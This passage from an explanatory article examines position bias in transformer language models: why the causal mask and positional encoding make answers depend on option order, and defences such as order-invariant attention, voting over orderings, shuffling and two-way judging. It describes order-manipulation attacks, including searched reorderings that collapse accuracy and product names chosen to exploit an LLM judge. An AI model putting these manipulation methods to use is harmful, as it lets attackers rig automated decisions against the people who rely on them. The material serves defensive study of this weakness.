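weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / sum of e^score(i, m) over every permitted token m

The model calculates qᵢ (the query) and kⱼ (the key) from the two tokens' representations, and d is the length of these lists.

The formulas depend on order only because the designer adds a causal mask and positional encoding. The mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and the encoding supplies each token's position. RoPE, a popular encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

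A made-up example shows the effect of the mask alone. The input has four tokens: a question, "copper", "tin", and a final token from which the model produces its answer. Their starting values are 0, 4, 1 and 0. There is no positional encoding, and each token attends equally to every token the mask allows.

| | Copper first | Tin first |
|---|---|---|
| Copper after one layer | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Tin after one layer | 1.67 | 0.50 |
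| Final token after one layer | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Final token after two layers | 1.23 | 0.85 |

When copper comes first, its new value is the average of the question's value and its own, (0 + 4) / 2. When copper comes second, the average also includes tin's value, (0 + 1 + 4) / 3. The final token averages all four starting values in either order, so its value after the first layer is the same. In the second layer, its average includes the new values of copper and tin, which depend on the order, so from that layer on the order affects the answer.

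Removing positional encoding alone does not stop order from affecting a model's answers. When Egressy and Stühmer removed it from Gemma 2B, trained for the PIQA test, the gap between random-order and worst-order accuracy grew from 7.3 to 10.8 points. When they kept the encoding but let prompt tokens attend to later ones, the gap was still 6.3 points.

The mask also helps explain why rearranging only the wrong options can change an answer, since an option's representation includes information from whatever precedes it. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model was shown a picture of a clock with Mickey Mouse on it. "Mickey Mouse" was the second option in both orders, but rearranging the other three changed the model's answer to "Bugs Bunny", with or without letter labels. They identify positional encoding and the causal mask as the main causes of such changes in three models with 3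 to 7 billion parameters, and numerical rounding as a lesser cause.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) traces the effect of positional encoding through the attention formula and concludes that reordering changes the probabilities of the possible answers but doesn't necessarily change the answer.

### What the theory of position bias proves

In the example above, the option listed first contributes 27% of the final token's value after two layers, and the second contributes 15%. After a third layer, the shares are 20% and 6%. The first option's advantage grows because later tokens draw on it both directly and through the tokens in between. Most of the rest comes from the question, which precedes both options.

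Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the share of token j in any later token's context at depth t is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, for every j after the first

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. As layers are added, this limit falls towards zero and the first token's share approaches 100%, whatever the text says. A sliding-window mask, which lets each token draw only on a fixed number of recent ones, slows the process without stopping it. With a prefix mask, which makes the first K tokens available to every token, the influence ends up spread over those K tokens.

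Positional encoding can instead favour nearby tokens. One kind subtracts a fixed penalty m from the attention score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that, at depth t, the most influential token is then about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens at depth 10 and 190 at depth 20. RoPE favours nearby tokens less strongly, and greater depth again shifts influence towards the start.

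These proofs assume limits on the size of the model's attention parameters. They cover a simplified network that consists only of attention, with one set of attention weights per layer and no residual connections. In a real transformer, residual connections add each token's input to the attention step's output. Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to retrieve the label of one of eight items, with the relevant item equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured earlier items more, whatever the encoding.

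The MIT News article *Unpacking the bias of large language models* describes the bias as growing when a model gains layers. Larger models usually have more layers (Qwen2.5 has 28 at 7 billion parameters and 80 at 72 billion), but the measurements don't show that larger models must favour the first item more. Llama 2's fixed-position gap, for instance, shrank from 29.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 5.0 at 70 billion.

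Residual connections, which preserve the influence of recent tokens, explain part of the mismatch. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) points out that real deep models don't concentrate all their influence on the first token. Its theory includes residual connections and estimates their strength in each layer. Across ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections (0 would be a perfect match).

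The profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the input than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) also derives a U-shape from the causal mask and residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. These theories give a reason to expect some position bias, but they don't predict whether a 70-billion-parameter model will change fewer answers than a 7-billion-parameter one.

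### What the training data add

A model can also learn position bias from its training data. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on examples in which the relevant item always came first or last. Networks with positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle, a U-shaped pattern. Those with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned to favour only the start. The U-shape didn't appear when the training data had no position bias, so in these small networks it depended on the data as well as the design.

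Zong and colleagues found signs of learned associations in Llama 2 13B when they compared its responses to the same reorderings of ARC-Challenge options under different labels. The correlation was 0.76 between capital and lower-case letters but only 0.36 between capital letters and Roman numerals, although accuracy under attack was similar with all three sets of labels. The attention mask and the type of position encoding were the same throughout, so the model had probably learned associations specific to each set.

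### Can a larger model learn to ignore order?

One way to ignore order is to put the items into a standard sequence, such as alphabetical order, before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with a causal mask can't do this within the input's own positions, however many layers it has. Reordering shuffled items means moving at least one of them to an earlier position, and the mask blocks information from moving in that direction. The task becomes possible without the mask, or with blank "scratch" tokens after the input.

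This doesn't prove that larger models must remain sensitive to order, because a model can choose between options without sorting them. In the copper and tin example, if neither option drew on the other, then in either order copper would be 2.00 and tin 0.50 after one layer, and the final token would be 0.94 after two. An ordinary model could learn to give very little weight to connections between options and to rely little on their positions.

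A model could only approximately keep the options separate, because attention gives every permitted token a weight above zero. An approximation is good enough when one option is well ahead, but a small remaining effect of order can decide a close choice. More parameters could help a model separate the options, and better knowledge could put the right option further ahead. Training generally doesn't push a model to remove the effect of order completely, because order carries meaning in most text.

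Alur and colleagues suggest that scratch space may partly explain why reasoning before answering helps models. To reduce the effect of input order, a model could use its reasoning to list the options in a standard order or examine them one by one. It would still have to read them from the original prompt, so their original order could still affect its answer.

### Building the guarantee into the model

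Set-LLM (Egressy and Stühmer) removes the effect of option order by changing both the position numbers and the attention mask. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6, so no option comes before another. Word order within an option still counts. The new mask lets the question and the options attend to each other but blocks attention between different options.

Shared positions alone wouldn't be enough. In an example from Egressy and Stühmer, one input praises Paris and criticises London, and another does the reverse. Both inputs have the same words at the same shared positions, so without the block the model couldn't tell which opinion belonged to which city.

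Their theorem concerns the table of token representations, X, with one row per token. If P is a reordering of whole options, then

layer(PX) = P · layer(X)

The proof shows that moving an option moves its rows in the output without changing their contents. The option's tokens keep their position numbers and the permitted connections move with them, so the attention weights move too. The model produces its answer from a token that isn't part of any option, so that token's row stays the same, and therefore the answer does too.

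The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the differences build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models in 16-bit precision but tested them in 32-bit, which is slower, and found no inconsistencies in those tests.

Random-order and worst-order scores were identical in all 20 combinations of five models and four tests. The theorem also covers the CommonsenseQA orders that weren't tested. The adapted Llama models still became more accurate with size, scoring 81.7% on PIQA at 1 billion parameters, 88.4% at 3 billion and 91.6% at 8 billion, but the drop under attack was zero at every size. In the worst order, the adapted 1B model matched the ordinary 3B model, and the adapted 3B model beat the ordinary 8B model, which scored 86.3%.

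The change didn't generally reduce accuracy. With options in random order, the adapted models beat the ordinary ones in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The adapted models need retraining, though, because the new positions and mask disrupt what the original model learned. Cheng and colleagues used a similar design for models that read images. Their altered models lost some average accuracy at first, but recovered much of it after being trained to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities.

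Other recent designs also separate the candidates. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) keeps the causal mask within each candidate. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* reports that separating the options in the model Von 1.2 eliminated all answer changes on its order test.

Only someone who can modify the model can use these designs, and the prompt must mark which items form a set. If the provider reveals answer probabilities, a customer of a closed model can get a similar guarantee by scoring each option separately. *Seeing the Options* (2026) notes that this scoring doesn't depend on order. It takes one run per option, but the model can't compare the options directly, which may matter when two are nearly alike.

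### Voting over every order

Another method leaves the model unchanged, runs every ordering of the options, and picks the option the model chooses most often. The attacker's ordering makes no difference because the operator always runs the same set of prompts. This holds exactly only if the model answers each prompt the same way every time and the tie-breaking rule ignores position. With k options, the method takes k! runs per question.

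On MMLU, Zong and colleagues tested voting and two corrections that need less computation. The last three columns show accuracy under the searched attack, first without a defence and then with each correction.

| Model | Original order | Vote over all orders | No defence | Contextual calibration | PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.91% | 33.64% | 6.17% | 5.24% | 6.43% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.22% | 48.53% | 18.33% | 20.02% | 19.26% |
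| Llama 2 70B | 64.68% | 65.37% | 33.16% | 35.77% | not tested |

Voting across orders worked better on the larger models. The 70B model finished slightly above its original accuracy, while the 7B model remained seven points below its own. A vote can still produce the correct answer despite a few bad orders, as long as the model picks the correct option more often than any other. On about 32% of the questions, the 70B model answered wrong in at least one order but the vote was still correct.

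Voting doesn't always lower a small model's accuracy. In Egressy and Stühmer's test, a 1B Llama model trained for PIQA scored 79.5% with voting, compared with a random-order accuracy of 79.6%. Tie-breaking may account for some of the losses in Zong and colleagues' test. A model that always answered A would give each of four options six votes, so the result would depend entirely on the rule for ties.

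Running fewer orders takes less compute but no longer guarantees the same result for every starting order. Egressy and Stühmer point out that voting over rotations takes only k runs, but two starting orders can still produce different winners.

### Why correcting a fixed bias fails

Contextual calibration and PriDe both estimate how strongly a model favours each answer letter, then adjust its probabilities to compensate. Contextual calibration makes the estimate by replacing the options with empty content such as "N/A". If a model favours A on every question, this correction can weaken a blind attack that relies on that preference.

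In a searched attack, the attacker looks for a different weakness on each question. Suppose B is correct on one question, and the attacker finds an order in which the model gives B a probability of 40% and C 45%. On another question C is correct, and the attacker finds an order in which the model gives B 45% and C 40%. The correction must raise B relative to C to fix the first answer and lower B relative to C to fix the second, so no single set of adjustments can fix both.

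This matches the table, where neither correction raised accuracy under attack by more than three points. PriDe slightly improved accuracy in the original order, from 40.9% to 42.6% for the 7B model, so a test that used only that order would have made it look modestly successful.

### Shuffling, sorting and judging twice

An operator can take the choice of order away from an attacker by shuffling the items before the model reads them. This takes almost no extra compute and needs only one run. The operator can then expect random-order accuracy instead of worst-order accuracy. For one of Egressy and Stühmer's ordinary Gemma 2B models, that meant 56.3% instead of 26.9% on ARC-Challenge.

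Shuffling doesn't make the answer stable, because the same applicant could win under one shuffle and lose under the next even with no attacker involved. An attacker who can resubmit a request can keep trying until a shuffle gives the desired result, so the operator should limit retries or keep the first result.

Sorting the items by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, makes the submitted order irrelevant without extra model runs. But the model's position bias remains, and an attacker may be able to exploit the rule. If the model favours the first product listed, a seller can give its product a name that starts with A.

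With only two candidates, full protection takes two comparisons, one in each order. The operator declares a winner if the same candidate wins both and treats disagreement as a tie, so neither candidate can win merely because of its position. This is voting over all orders with k = 2, where a disagreement gives each candidate one vote.

A more consistent judge leaves fewer ties. Given the rates of changed verdicts reported earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 would tie on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs, but GPT-5.4 would tie on about two thirds of the story pairs it decided in Mazur's benchmark. If the operator has to pick one candidate, choosing whichever came first would make the attack possible again, so something else must settle the tie, such as price, a human decision or a coin toss.

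### When the model changes

A defence that depends on one model's bias can fail or do harm after an update. Falcon-7B scored 70.9% on MMLU when the correct answer was always at A and 3.8% when it was always at B. MPT-7B, a model of the same size, scored 0.8% at A and 75.4% at B. A correction estimated on Falcon would lower the probability of A, which MPT already rarely chooses.

After a change of model, voting over every order and judging two candidates in both orders still prevent the submitted order from deciding the result, but the quality of the results can change. Under voting, Llama 2 13B lost 3.7 points of its original MMLU accuracy, while WizardLM-13B, which has the same number of parameters, lost 18.4. A new judge could also turn many more comparisons into ties. Set-LLM's guarantee also depends on how the operator runs the model, so it needs retesting after a switch from 32-bit to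 16-bit arithmetic, even if the parameters stay the same.

The operator should repeat the original tests with the defence switched on, using the same items and orderings. The provider of a closed model may change the system without changing its name, so the operator also needs to rerun a small fixed set of prompts regularly.
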